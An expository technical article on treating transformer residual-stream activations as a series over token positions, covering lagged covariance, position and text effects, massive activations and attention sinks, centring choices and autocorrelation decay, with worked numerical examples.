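# Statistical Analysis of Transformer Residual-Stream Activations Across Token Positions

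## Activations as a series over token positions

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model has a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before predicting the next token. Recording the vectors at one layer as the model processes a text gives an ordered series, with one vector per token. Researchers analyze this series of residual-stream activations much as economists or neuroscientists analyze measurements made over time. They examine how similar vectors are at a given distance apart, whether the vectors' statistics stay the same throughout a text, and which parts of the vectors change slowly. They hope to learn what the model represents as it processes the text, but the series' unusual origin limits what these familiar methods can show.

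### The array of activations

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the variant in the Llama models, whose design strongly influenced later open models. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each of the $T$ tokens of a text into a vector of $d$ numbers. A stack of layers then transforms this $T \times d$ array, and each layer contains two blocks. The attention block works across positions. For each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens of the text, uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the token's own vector. A causal mask sets the weights on all later tokens to zero. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. If $H_i$ is the array that enters block $i$,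 then

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(H_i)),$$

where $F_i$ is the attention or feed-forward computation and Norm rescales each token's vector to a standard length. After the last block a linear map turns each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Because every block adds to its input, the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and describe it as a communication channel between blocks because the sum itself does no processing. In their account, only attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. A model with no layers can therefore at best learn which token tends to follow the current one.

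An activation is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position, and a channel is one of its $d$ coordinates. A full recording has four indices, $x^{(\ell)}_{n,t,j}$, for text $n$, position $t$, layer $\ell$ and channel $j$, with the embedding as layer 0. These arrays get large quickly. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) used a test batch of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each on a model with 1,280 channels, which gives about 168 million numbers per layer.

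Position and layer are both ordered, so either could serve as time. Here $t$ is the token position, and the layer is fixed. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) instead used layer as time in *Transformer Dynamics*. They took only the last token of each text and followed its vector through Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 channels, with one snapshot before each attention block and one before each feed-forward block, 64 in all. Along the layer axis, each snapshot is the previous one plus the output of the block between them. Work on both axes uses words such as "trajectory" and "velocity", but a result about one axis implies nothing about the other.

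### What one activation can depend on

At a fixed layer, the rule that produces an activation is

$$x^{(\ell)}_t = G_\ell\big(x^{(\ell-1)}_1, \ldots, x^{(\ell-1)}_t\big).$$

The model computes $x^{(\ell)}_t$ from the activations one layer down, at position $t$ and all earlier positions, and does not use the left neighbour at the same layer, $x^{(\ell)}_{t-1}$. For example, it computes the third token's layer-2 activation from the layer-1 activations of tokens 1, 2 and 3, and the second token's from those of tokens 1 and 2. The two results share most of their inputs, but neither is an input to the other. Overwriting the second token's layer-2 activation with random numbers would therefore leave the third token's layer-2 activation unchanged and would first affect the third token at layer 3.

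This restricts what transformers can compute, and Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, built a model without the restriction. In their Feedback Transformer, every position attends to a mixture of all layers at earlier positions. In one test, models had to track a walker on a small grid through 100 random moves, which is easy if one can store the current location and update it after each move. The standard transformer reached 68% accuracy and the feedback version 100%. According to the paper, each update of a stored state has to move up one layer, so a standard model can make only as many successive updates as it has layers. Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, make a smaller change. Each layer attends to its own finished outputs at earlier positions, so the left neighbour's output enters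 the computation.

If a rule $x^{(\ell)}_t \approx A\,x^{(\ell)}_{t-1}$ fitted to a standard model's activations predicts well, the matrix $A$ describes a regularity of the series, not a step in the network's computation, because the network has no such step. The regularity comes chiefly from the text, in which neighbouring words are related, and from the overlap between the inputs of neighbouring positions. At layer 0, once position effects are removed, only the text matters. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, show that the covariance between two embeddings there depends only on the statistics of the tokens and on how similar their embedding vectors are. A dynamical model of layer 0 would therefore be a model of the language the text is written in.

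When the model writes the text, it uses the last layer's activation at position $t$ to choose token $t+1$, which enters at layer 0 of the next position. So $x^{(\ell)}_t$ can affect $x^{(\ell)}_{t+1}$ through the remaining layers and the choice of token. When the text comes from outside, every token is fixed beforehand, so $x^{(\ell)}_t$ cannot affect $x^{(\ell)}_{t+1}$ in this way.

### Means, covariances and lags

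Fix a layer and drop its index. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over a large population of texts. The mean activation at position $t$ is $\mu_t = \mathbb{E}[x_t]$, and the covariance matrix between positions $s$ and $t$ is

$$C_{s,t} = \mathbb{E}\big[(x_s-\mu_s)(x_t-\mu_t)^\top\big].$$

This is a $d \times d$ table whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is positive when channel $j$ at position $s$ and channel $k$ at position $t$ tend to lie above their means in the same texts. When $s=t$, it is the ordinary covariance matrix of the activations at that position.

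A series is stationary when its statistics are the same at every position and dependence between positions varies only with the distance between them. In the weaker sense that concerns means and covariances alone, $\mu_t$ is then one vector $\mu$ for all $t$, and $C_{s,t}$ depends only on the lag $\tau = t-s$. A single lagged covariance matrix now describes all pairs of positions $\tau$ tokens apart:

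$$\Gamma(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t-\mu)(x_{t+\tau}-\mu)^\top\big].$$

The estimator averages the product over all pairs at that lag within each text and then averages over texts, so no pair spans two texts.

A text of three tokens in a model with two channels shows the arithmetic. Let the activations be $(1,2)$, $(3,2)$ and $(5,5)$. Their mean is $(3,3)$, and subtracting it leaves $(-2,-1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(2,2)$. Averaging the products of these vectors with themselves gives the covariance matrix, and averaging the two products of neighbours gives the lagged covariance matrix at lag 1:

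$$\Gamma(0)=\begin{pmatrix} 8/3 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Gamma(1)=\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ -1 & -1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

$\Gamma(1)$, unlike $\Gamma(0)$, is not symmetric. Its upper right entry pairs channel 1 with channel 2 one token later, and its lower left entry pairs channel 2 with channel 1 one token later. The information about order is in this asymmetry, and reversing the text would swap the two entries. The trace of $\Gamma(1)$, the sum of its diagonal, is $-1/2$, which is the average dot product of neighbouring centred activations. Dividing it by the trace of $\Gamma(0)$, which is $14/3$, gives an autocorrelation of about $-0.11$. Cagnetta and Acevedo define autocorrelation this way, with one number per lag, and note that it discards the off-diagonal entries.

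The example also assumes that the mean can be taken from the text's own three positions, since there is only one text. Subtracting that mean pushes down the dot products between different tokens, so part of the $-0.11$ is an artefact of centring. Some work does not subtract the mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) starts from the second-moment matrix, the average of $x_t x_t^\top$ over tokens. For the three tokens above, every entry of that matrix is at least 11, while the entries of $\Gamma(0)$ are at most $8/3$. The mean accounts for all of the difference.

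Stationarity also lets an average along one text stand in for an average over many texts, provided that dependence fades with distance. There is little reason to expect transformer activations to be stationary, because the number of tokens an activation draws on grows from one at position 1 to two hundred at position 200. Most open models encode position with rotary embedding, which is meant to make attention scores depend only on the distance between two tokens. But Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point out that attention weights have to sum to one over a set of tokens that grows with position, so absolute position enters through the softmax denominator. In their measurements on three models, the trace of absolute position in attention scores was strongest over the first five tokens, fell by a factor of about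 four over the next seven, and then halved again. Departures from stationarity of this kind should therefore be concentrated near the start of a text, though others, such as a gradual build-up of content, need not be.

### Concepts as directions, and sparse autoencoders

Researchers are rarely interested in individual channels. A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model encodes a concept, such as the text being a legal document, as a direction in activation space. An activation is then approximately a sum $a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \ldots$ of concept directions $d_i$, weighted by how strongly each concept is present. Projecting a text's activations onto one direction reduces the series of vectors to a series of single numbers, which is far easier to study. But the assumption may fail. Cagnetta and Acevedo observe that a model need not write a variable along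 the same direction at different positions. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) object that assuming directions can be manipulated independently means assuming that concepts vary independently, and they cite growing evidence that representations have a richer geometry.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions without anyone naming the concepts first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a 2023 paper of that title, gives the motive: in the residual stream there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with single channels. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer by this method, and trained SAEs are now publicly available for several larger models. An SAE has an encoder, which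 turns an activation $x_t$ into a long list of numbers $z_t$ that are mostly zero, and a dictionary $D$ with one direction per entry of the list. In the form that Lubana and colleagues give, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\lVert x_t - D z_t\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t)\Big),$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and $R$, often the sum of the absolute values in $z_t$, penalises the use of many entries. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its activity at each token, is a feature.

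A dictionary for the three-token text could have three directions for the two channels: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The exact code for $(5,5)$ with the least total activity uses only the diagonal, at 7.07, whereas the two axes would need 5 each. The corresponding codes for $(1,2)$ and $(3,2)$ use the diagonal, at 1.41 and 2.83, plus one unit of one axis. The diagonal feature is therefore active on three consecutive tokens, a persistence of 3, while each axis feature is active on one. This run does not affect the training objective, which is a sum over tokens and so has the same value in any token order.

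### Differences from an ordinary time series

Activation data consist of many short records, whereas a textbook time series is often a single long one, such as a century of monthly temperatures. Having many records helps with questions about stationarity. In the example, channel 1 goes 1, 3, 5, and no analysis of that text alone can distinguish a trend shared by all texts from chance drift in one. With a thousand texts, one can average channel 1 at each position and see whether the average changes with position.

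After its mean is subtracted, a text of $T$ tokens yields a covariance matrix across channels with rank at most $T-1$. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used texts of 1,024 tokens and 1,280 channels, so a single text leaves at least 257 directions in which the estimated variance is exactly zero. Ruscio and colleagues used texts of 256 tokens, which would leave at least 1,025 such directions in a model of the same width. Any method that inverts a covariance matrix has to pool texts or reduce the number of dimensions first.

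The first position can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer is a fixed function of the first token. Many models automatically put the same start token before every text, which makes the first activation identical across texts, with zero variance and zero covariance with every later position. Yet later tokens often give the first position a large share of their attention, a pattern called an attention sink. Researchers disagree on whether the start token or the position is responsible. Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8 (counting from 0) and found that the sink moved with it, and that putting an uncommon word first suppressed the sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports a similar swap with position 16 in three models, where sinks formed both at the relocated token and at the start of the text. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026)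 reports that models without a start token also have the sink. Both the token and the position seem to contribute. Even in Ruscio and colleagues' experiment, the first position of the Llama model kept a sink strength of 0.59 after the start token was moved, compared with 0.92 at the token's new position. Under either explanation, statistical analyses need to treat the first position separately.

Text from a corpus gives every model with the same tokenizer the same input series, so differences in the activations reflect the models. When a model generates the text, the input series depends on the model's earlier activations and on the random choice of tokens, so differences between two models' activations reflect differences in the text as well as in the models.

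Finally, the channels are partly an arbitrary choice of axes, unlike the variables in a weather record, where a mixture of temperature and rainfall would not be an equally good measurement. Blocks exchange information with the residual stream through matrices, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted that one can rotate the stream and all these matrices together and keep the same model. Thrash and colleagues use this to rotate the streams of Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models so that unimportant directions fall on axes they can delete. Normalisation limits this freedom somewhat, since standard LayerNorm subtracts the average over channels, which singles out one direction. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) says that per-channel gains also mark out axes, although Sun and colleagues note that one can merge such gains into the next matrix.

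In trained models, some axes of the residual stream are nonetheless special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah randomly rotated a finished model and found that its loss changed far less than loss varies between training runs. They also measured kurtosis, the heaviness of a distribution's tails, across the channels of single activations. Kurtosis should be 3 if no axis is special, but in ordinary models it was far higher because a few channels take extreme values. When they trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the blocks, performance stayed the same and kurtosis in the stream fell to almost exactly 3. They tentatively attribute the high kurtosis in ordinary models to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately.

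Statements about single channels therefore need more care than statements about lengths, angles and traces, which rotation preserves. Turning the axes of the three-token example by 45 degrees changes its lagged covariance matrix to

$$\Gamma(1)=\begin{pmatrix} -1/4 & 3/4\\ -5/4 & -1/4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Channel 1, which had no covariance with itself one token later, now has some, while the trace is still $-1/2$.

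## Average effects of position and text, and outlying values

Before comparing activations at different positions, a researcher has to decide which mean to subtract from them. The choice matters because the average activation depends both on where a token stands and on which text it comes from. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate the two influences with the arithmetic of two-way analysis of variance. For text $n$ and position $t$ they write

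$$x_{n,t} = \mu + p_t + c_n + r_{n,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the global mean, over all texts and positions. The position effect $p_t$ is the positional mean at $t$ minus $\mu$, the text effect $c_n$ is the sequence mean of text $n$ minus $\mu$, and the remainder $r_{n,t}$ is whatever the other three terms leave over. Each term is a vector with one entry per channel, and computing them takes nothing but averages. For a single channel and two texts of three tokens, the result looks like this:

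| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 6 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Text B | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Position effect | +1 | −2 | +1 | |

The global mean is 4. For the second token of text B, adding the position effect of −2 and the text effect of −1 gives 1. The actual value is 0, so the remainder is −1. The remainders are 0, 1, −1 for text A and 0, −1, 1 for text B. The squared deviations from the global mean sum to 22, of which position accounts for 12, text for 6 and the remainders for 4. These three parts add up exactly to the total for any complete table, even one of random numbers.

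Two texts are far too few to trust the split. If the six values were independent random numbers, position would still account for 40% of the sum of squares on average. With random values for 6,400 texts of 512 tokens each, it would account for less than 0.02%.

### Position effects in trained models

Song and Zhong took their main measurements on 6,400 sequences from web pages, Wikipedia and code. Most of the sequences were 512 tokens long. They left out the first token because it distorts the results. The table gives averages over layers, with ranges across the text collections.

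| Model | How the model encodes position | Estimated rank of position effects | Relative norm | Cosine between position and text effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vector added to the embedding | 11.4–11.7 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BERT | learned vector added to the embedding | 12.5–12.6 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BLOOM | attention penalty that grows with distance | 10.0–10.2 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.15–0.16 |
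| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 8.7–9.4 | 0.07–0.21 | 0.19–0.32 |

The rank is the number of directions in which the position effects vary more than noise would explain. It ranges from 9 to 13, which is very low for spaces of 768 to 4,096 dimensions.

The relative norm compares the spread of the position effects along their strongest direction with the spread of all centred activations along theirs. It is easily mistaken for a share of variance. Suppose that position varied along one direction with variance 1 and content along 700 other directions with variance 0.9 each. The relative norm would be 1, but position would account for about 0.2% of the variance. GPT-2's relative norm of 0.84 means that position is among the strongest single influences on its activations, but does not show how much of the total variance position explains.

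Song and Zhong describe position and text effects as nearly orthogonal, and suggest that this helps the model process the two separately. They put the baseline for random directions at about 0.1. The values for GPT-2 and BERT are below this baseline, but those for BLOOM and Llama 2 are above it, so the claim is much weaker for Llama 2, the only model in the table whose position encoding is still common.

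According to *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025), Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 all use rotary encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to position and adds nothing to the embedding. Llama 2 also uses rotary encoding, and its relative norm at layer 0 was accordingly 0.04, compared with 1.00 in GPT-2 on web text. Any larger position effect in a rotary model has to develop in later layers.

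Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, studied how mean activations come to differ by position. They further trained several versions of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) that differed in position encoding, and averaged activations at each position over 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct means. By layer 7, the means differed across the whole text. In a version where each token could attend only to the latest 512 tokens, the number of distinct positional means grew by 512 with every layer. Positional information therefore seems to form first at the beginning of the text and spread to later positions, even in models without position encoding, where only the causal mask distinguishes positions.

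Comparable figures for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The evidence that rotary models have position effects looks strong, but it isn't safe to assume the effects are small in a current model without measuring them.

### What the spiral shows

Song and Zhong also plotted the position effects along their first two principal components. The first is the direction in which the data vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first. In many layers, the points for successive positions formed a smooth curve, often a spiral. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) independently reported a helix in a translation-style transformer with a separate encoder and decoder. These curves alone do not establish that the model represents position by an angle, like the hand of a clock.

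Song and Zhong's own mathematics offers a less exciting explanation. Let $G$ be the table of cosine similarities between the position effects at every pair of positions, and suppose that it changes smoothly from one position to the next. Their first theorem says that a small number $k$ of slow cosine waves then reproduces $G$ with a scaled error of at most

$$\frac{6}{(8k)^m}\times D_m,$$

where $D_m$ is the largest $m$-th order difference in $G$, suitably scaled and with the table reflected at its edges. For $k=10$ and $m=2$, the factor in front is below 0.001. The proof uses no property of transformers, so any smooth series of vectors will have low rank and low frequency. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies accounted for 95.4% of the table of dot products between position effects, and the ten lowest for 99.7%.

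The same thing happens in other fields. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, comment on Shinn's paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which shows that data that are merely smooth, or that contain one signal at slightly different times, yield oscillating principal components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifted signals. If channel $i$ carries a bump $z(t)$ with a small shift $\tau_i$, then

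$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t),$$

and the derivative $z'$ appears as an extra component, although there is only one underlying signal. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, links principal components to Fourier waves in systems whose statistics are the same at every location.

Four positions arranged in a ring are enough to produce a circle. Let each have similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the position opposite:

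$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After centring removes a constant pattern, this matrix has two equally strong components, $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$. Plotting one against the other places the positions in order around a circle, even though the matrix only encodes that neighbours are similar. A text has two ends, so its positions usually form an arch instead of a closed circle, and weaker components add higher-frequency waves.

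Richer structure can be distinguished from this artefact. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which studies networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, describes the artefact's typical pattern, in which each component has its own frequency and the slower components explain more variance. The networks it studied departed from this pattern, for example by separating even from odd proton numbers. A spiral of positional means that fits the pattern is evidence that the means vary smoothly with position, but of little else.

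Smoothness itself is still a real finding. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems, the ten lowest frequencies explained only about half of its $G$. When they fed BLOOM random tokens, its curve stayed smooth, and the ten lowest frequencies explained 95.6% of $G$. BLOOM therefore makes its average activation change gradually with position even without typical document openings or an order of topics, so these cannot be the source of the curve.

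Positional means may change in a way that no single text does. If every text switched abruptly from one state to another at its own random position, the means would change gradually between the two states. Checking for this requires activations from the individual texts, or at least their spread around the mean at each position.

The plot also cannot show whether the model uses the curve. Dong and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the activations that feed attention and measuring perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. In their rotary model, deleting the position effects of the first four tokens raised perplexity from 6.06 to above 1,000, whereas deleting those of tokens 4 to 256 raised it only to 6.11. The jump above 1,000 cannot come simply from lost information about position, because blocking everything that the first four tokens pass on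 through attention, a larger deletion, raised perplexity only to 11.98. More likely, deleting the position effects turned very unusual vectors into average-looking ones, which disrupted attention everywhere else.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

The first token is unusual partly because a few of its channels can take enormous values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named these values massive activations, using "activation" for a single entry of the vector. Their loose criterion is a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B the largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. That model's massive values all lay in two of its 4,096 channels, at the starting token and the first full stop or newline. In Llama 2 13B they occurred at the starting token alone. In Mixtral 8x7B they also occurred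 at some other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". Dropping the first position therefore removes all the massive values in Llama 2 13B, but not in the other two models.

These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the values to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their averages left it at 5.47. The model's performance therefore depends on the average values but not measurably on their variation, whereas a statistic based on variance would suggest the reverse.

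Massive values appear suddenly as depth increases. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks insert them and a few late blocks cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, with 72 blocks, block 14 inserts them and blocks 70 and 72 remove them. In their account, certain feed-forward blocks output about $\lambda (s\cdot h)^2$ in each affected channel, where $h$ is the normalised activation, $s$ is a direction shared by these channels and $\lambda$ is a very large gain. This would explain why the channels spike together and in fixed ratios. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the onset to a single layer, after which the direction stays stable. The cause is less settled, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation from earlier in the year holds for only a few models.

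One channel of this size can take over a cosine similarity. Suppose that two activations with 4,096 channels both have 2,557 in the first channel and values of size 0.3 in all the others. The first channel contributes $2557^2 \approx 6{,}538{,}000$ to their dot product, and the other 4,095 together contribute at most 369. Even if the two vectors have opposite signs in every one of those 4,095 channels, their cosine similarity is

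$$\frac{6{,}538{,}249-369}{6{,}538{,}249+369}\approx 0.9999.$$

If an ordinary activation matches one of them exactly in the other 4,095 channels but has 0.3 in the first, the cosine between the two is only about 0.02. In both cases, the first channel almost entirely determines the cosine.

Massive values also help explain the attention sinks at the first token. In a model with 4,096 channels, the normalisation before each block gives every activation a length of 64. The vector above then has about 64 in its first channel and less than 0.01 in the others. Later blocks therefore receive almost the same input whatever the token was. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that heads can use this constant input to form sinks. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, attention to these tokens adds a nearly constant term to the block's output at other positions. Leaving the sink token out of a dataset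 therefore does not remove its contribution to the remaining activations.

Sinks and massive values can nevertheless occur separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive values by changing the model's normalisation, and the sinks remained. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) define a sink as forming at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, averaged over later tokens. In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of their prompts and at layer 7 for 40, but the extreme value appeared abruptly at layer 6 in both groups. A screen for large values would therefore have missed the sink in the first group until layer 6.

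Massive values probably also distort the Llama 2 figures in the table above. Song and Zhong dropped the first token, but in Llama 2 7B the first full stop or newline also has massive values. The squared norm of one such vector can exceed the combined squared norms of all the ordinary tokens in a 512-token text. If this token falls at position $t$ with probability $q_t$, averaging over texts produces a position effect that is proportional to $q_t$ and lies along a single direction. The relative norm would then be roughly $\sqrt{\sum_t q_t^2}$, regardless of how the model encodes position.

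Song and Zhong's layer-by-layer results fit this explanation fairly well. Just above the embedding, nearly all the variation in Llama 2's position effects lay along a single direction. The relative norm stayed between 0.146 and 0.154 on web text through most of the tabulated layers, and started at about 0.22 on code. If every token is equally likely to be a full stop or newline, these figures correspond to one full stop or newline in about every 24 tokens of web text and every 11 tokens of code, which are plausible lengths for sentences and lines. The fit is poor for Wikipedia, where a relative norm of 0.06 would mean one in about 140 tokens. The explanation is therefore incomplete, but it is reason enough not to treat 0.07 to 0.21 as a measure of how strongly Llama 2 represents position.

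### Channels with heavy tails

Some channels have large activations at many tokens rather than just a few. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 of these outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, using a magnitude above 6 as the main criterion. None of them coincided with a massive channel. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used the same threshold on their model and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels in a typical layer exceeded it at least once in the test batch.

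Such channels raise the cosine similarity between all pairs of tokens. If one channel is always 20 and the other 4,095 have values of size 0.3 that are unrelated between tokens, two tokens have a cosine similarity of 400/769, or about 0.52. Subtracting the global mean removes this added similarity completely if the channel is constant, but only partly if it varies.

Kurtosis detects channels like these without a threshold. It is the average fourth power of an activation's $d$ entries divided by the square of their average second power, both computed after subtracting the entries' mean. Normally distributed entries give 3, while a vector with a single nonzero entry gives roughly $d$, which is over 4,000 in Llama 2 7B. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found high kurtosis in ordinary models, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied one fixed random rotation to the same recorded activations.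 The heavy tails therefore depend on large values lining up with particular channels. High kurtosis indicates that some axes are special, but, as they note, a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that none are.

Rotation is useful for diagnosis but does not change the cosine similarities. It would spread a value of 2,557 over 4,096 channels at about 40 each, so no channel would stand out, but the cosine of 0.9999 above would stay the same.

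### Which mean to subtract

Each kind of centring removes different terms of the decomposition. Applied to the two texts from the beginning of the section, the options give the following values:

| Subtract | What remains | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean | position effect, text effect, remainder | 2, 0, 1 | 0, −4, 1 |
| Positional mean | text effect, remainder | 1, 2, 0 | −1, −2, 0 |
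| Sequence mean | position effect, remainder | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −3, 2 |
| All three effects | remainder | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 |

Global centring keeps the dip at position 2 that both texts share. A method for detecting changes within a text could easily misclassify this dip as a change in content. Per-position centring removes the dip and keeps the lasting difference between the texts, so it suits questions about topic or style. It requires many texts with comparable positions.

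Text effects carry information about which document a sequence comes from. In GPT-2, Song and Zhong found an average cosine similarity of 0.44 between the text effects of sequences from the same web document, and 0.10 between those of sequences from different documents. In Llama 2 on Wikipedia, the averages were 0.60 and 0.47, a much smaller difference.

Per-text centring removes this lasting content. It suits questions about movement within a text, and Yang and Song use it before computing how the variation among a prompt's tokens is distributed across directions. But it keeps the position effects, lowers the autocorrelation, and hides any timescale as long as the text. It also makes the centred value at each position depend on later tokens, because the sequence mean includes them. The model has not seen those tokens when it computes the activation, so a test of how well early activations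 predict later ones should not use this mean.

None of these choices corrects for massive values. If the first token has a value of 2,557 in one channel and the other tokens have almost nothing there, the sequence mean of a 64-token text is about 40 in that channel. Subtracting this mean leaves every other token with about −40 there, so two unrelated tokens whose other channels have size 0.3 have a cosine similarity of about 0.81. In a 512-token text, the similarity is about 0.06. The global mean causes the same problem if it includes the first token.

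Subtracting the positional mean handles the first token better, but in Llama 2 7B it would leave a standard deviation of about 141, hundreds of times the ordinary size. It does little for the first full stop, which falls at a different position in each text. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation makes things worse for the ordinary tokens. In the 512-token text, the one massive value raises its channel's standard deviation to about 113, so a normal value of 0.3 shrinks to less than 0.003. It is safer to identify massive tokens by the length of their activation vectors, exclude them before computing any mean or standard deviation, and report their number and positions.

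## Autocorrelation and persistent hidden variables

Once a researcher has chosen a mean and dealt with massive values, the simplest way to compare two positions is to average the dot product of their activations over many texts. Cagnetta and Acevedo use this average to study how long a model retains information. For example, a paragraph might stay on the topic of tax law for a hundred tokens. If the model encodes the topic along the same direction at each token, activations within the paragraph should stay similar over long lags. The reverse inference, from long-range similarity to hidden variables that the model keeps track of, is harder.

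### From matching tokens to matching activations

Cagnetta and Acevedo measure every lag backwards from the last position $T$. At a fixed layer, their autocorrelation function is

$$c(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_{T-\tau}-\mu_{T-\tau})\cdot(x_T-\mu_T)\big]}{\sqrt{v_{T-\tau}\,v_T}},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the positional mean and $v_t$ is the average squared length of $x_t-\mu_t$. The numerator is the trace of the covariance matrix $C_{T-\tau,T}$, and the denominator makes $c(0)=1$. Rotating all activations together leaves the function unchanged. It does not require stationarity, because each position has its own mean and scale. The price is that each text contributes only one pair of positions per lag, and that the curve describes the end of a text.

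For the tokens themselves, the function has a simple meaning. Represent each token by a vector with a 1 in the entry for that token and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't, so its average is the probability of a match. If token $i$ has the same frequency $p_i$ at every position, subtracting the means removes $\sum_i p_i^2$, the probability that two unrelated tokens match by chance. After scaling,

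$$c_{\text{tok}}(\tau)=\frac{P(X_{T-\tau}=X_T)-\sum_i p_i^2}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

At layer 0, embedding vectors replace these vectors of zeros and ones. If the embedding vectors were all orthogonal and equally long, the layer-0 curve would be identical to the token curve. Random vectors in hundreds of dimensions nearly meet these conditions. In a trained embedding, two different words with similar vectors count as a partial match.

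Consider a language with only two tokens, in which each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Both tokens are equally common, so they match by chance half the time. Neighbours match with probability 0.9, which gives $c(1)=(0.9-0.5)/0.5=0.8$. Tokens two positions apart match if the chain switched twice or not at all, which has probability 0.82 and gives $c(2)=0.64$. In general the probability of a match is $(1+0.8^\tau)/2$, so

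$$c(\tau)=0.8^\tau.$$

The autocorrelation is multiplied by 0.8 with each additional token of lag, so it is 0.11 at lag 10 and 0.01 at lag 20. This factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of switching probabilities. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) prove that dependence fades exponentially for every chain with finitely many states, unless the chain cycles or gets stuck. The same holds if the chain is hidden and only the tokens it emits are observed. They measure dependence by mutual information, the number of bits that one token provides about another. When dependence is weak, mutual information behaves like the square of a correlation, so in this example it would be multiplied by 0.64 with each additional token.

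### Slower decay in hierarchical text

The same copying rule can also generate tokens through a tree. The symbol at the top produces two children, each of which copies it with probability 0.9, and this repeats for ten levels to give 1,024 tokens. The path from a token in the left half to one in the right half goes through the top symbol, with ten copying steps on each side, so their correlation is $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.01. Such tokens are 512 positions apart on average, and in the chain the correlation at lag 512 is below $10^{-49}$.

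Lin and Tegmark generalize this. Dependence decays exponentially with the number of steps through the tree, but that number grows only logarithmically with the lag $\tau$. Dependence therefore decays with lag as a power law, $\tau^{-k}$ for some constant $k$, which is eventually much larger than any decaying exponential. They found roughly this decay between characters in English and French text, although the long-range dependence seemed to come mostly from markup in their Wikipedia sample and from poems in their French sample.

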